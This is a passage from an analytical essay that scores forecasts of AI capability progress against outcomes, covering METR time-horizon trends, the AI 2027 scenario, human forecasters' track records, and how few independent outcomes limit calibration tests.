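The long-run trend was too low by a factor of nearly four, and the two curves with constant doubling times of about four months were the closest. An early sign of this came within weeks of the original forecasts, when, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures*, OpenAI's new models fell on the faster curve that the AI 2027 team expected.

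With Farmer and Lafond's formula and the noise estimated earlier for AI, an 80% interval around the slow trend's forecast of 7 hours would run from about 2 to 25 hours. The actual result of 27 hours is just outside that interval, so it would have only mildly surprised a forecaster who used the slow trend and accounted for its past errors.

METR measured the 27-hour horizon on new, harder tasks, so the comparison may partly reflect the change of test. AI 2027's curves were originally for the 80% horizon, and applying them to the 50% horizon assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate. As Naam argues, a longer horizon on these tests does not establish that AI can do equally long jobs at work.

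In November, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, nearly the same as the pace since 2024 on the original task set. The time horizon of public models therefore shows no clear sign of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The acceleration may not have reached public models yet, the time horizon may be too noisy to show it, or the acceleration may be specific to Anthropic or its index.

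It is too early to judge METR's forecast of when models will reach a one-month horizon (167 hours). If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to 167 by about September 2027, more than a year before METR's 80% interval begins. Models are therefore on course to reach the milestone earlier than METR forecast, but a slowdown could still move the date into the interval.

### How human forecasters did

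People who forecast by judgment also mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that readers would have done well to assume that anything a company leader promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

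Some of Todd's predictions from March 2025 were extrapolations, which makes them a useful comparison with simulation. He correctly expected the main sources of progress, such as reinforcement learning and agent software, to keep working. But his figures for the end of 2026, which assumed that trends would continue, were too low. He expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and models reached 94% by September.

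Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a more specific mistake, about which tasks AI would be good at. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now estimates about 20 times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the author thinks the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's, a much smaller gap than Naam found. A model with a single measure of ability can't represent this kind of mistake.

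These results don't show that simulation beats judgment. METR's long-run trend underestimated the pace of progress, as did most of the experts. The company leaders overestimated it, as did the AI 2027 scenario for most quantities in 2025. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's more elaborate model moved the forecast dates back, but according to METR's later measurement, Anthropic's progress had already sped up by then. Simulation and judgment are also hard to separate here, because members of the AI Futures Project choose the model's inputs by judgment and adjust its output before they publish a forecast.

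The verdict also depends on which predictions are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the best-known public predictions about AI. Five had come due by August 2026, and the only correct one was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four all expected too much too soon, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger picks what it calls the loudest claims, which are more likely to be extreme, whereas Todd compared whole groups of forecasters.

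Timing adds to that bias. Until a milestone arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong, because their dates pass without it. A forecast of 2060 for an Automated Coder can't be shown to be too late until somebody builds one. A list of settled predictions therefore makes forecasters look too optimistic at first, even if most of them later prove too cautious.

### Calibration with so few outcomes

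We need many outcomes to test whether a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time. Even sound intervals have a 26% chance of missing at least two outcomes out of five. It would take about 30 independent outcomes to reliably distinguish 80% coverage from 60% coverage.

Forecasts about AI provide few independent tests because many of them depend on the overall pace of progress. A better training method, for example, may push benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue above their predicted ranges at the same time. The scenario's many predictions for 2025 are therefore closer to a few observations of that pace than to dozens of separate tests.

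Revisions also give a little evidence about the quality of the forecasts. A consistent forecaster shouldn't expect to move a probability in any particular direction, and should rarely move it far. Of the events given a 10% chance, at most one in five should later be raised to 50% or more. If more are, the 10% estimates were too low. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027. By November his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to build, was in 2027. One such move proves little, but several large moves in the same direction would suggest that the earlier intervals were too narrow or badly placed. So far the group's dates have moved later twice and earlier three times.

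The November forecasts may be hard to score because they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive had called for one in September, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. If companies do slow down and 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, someone will have to estimate what would have happened without the slowdown. The filtered model's median is the earliest, in February 2027. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, that will hardly count against the model, because it gave only even odds of arrival by that date.
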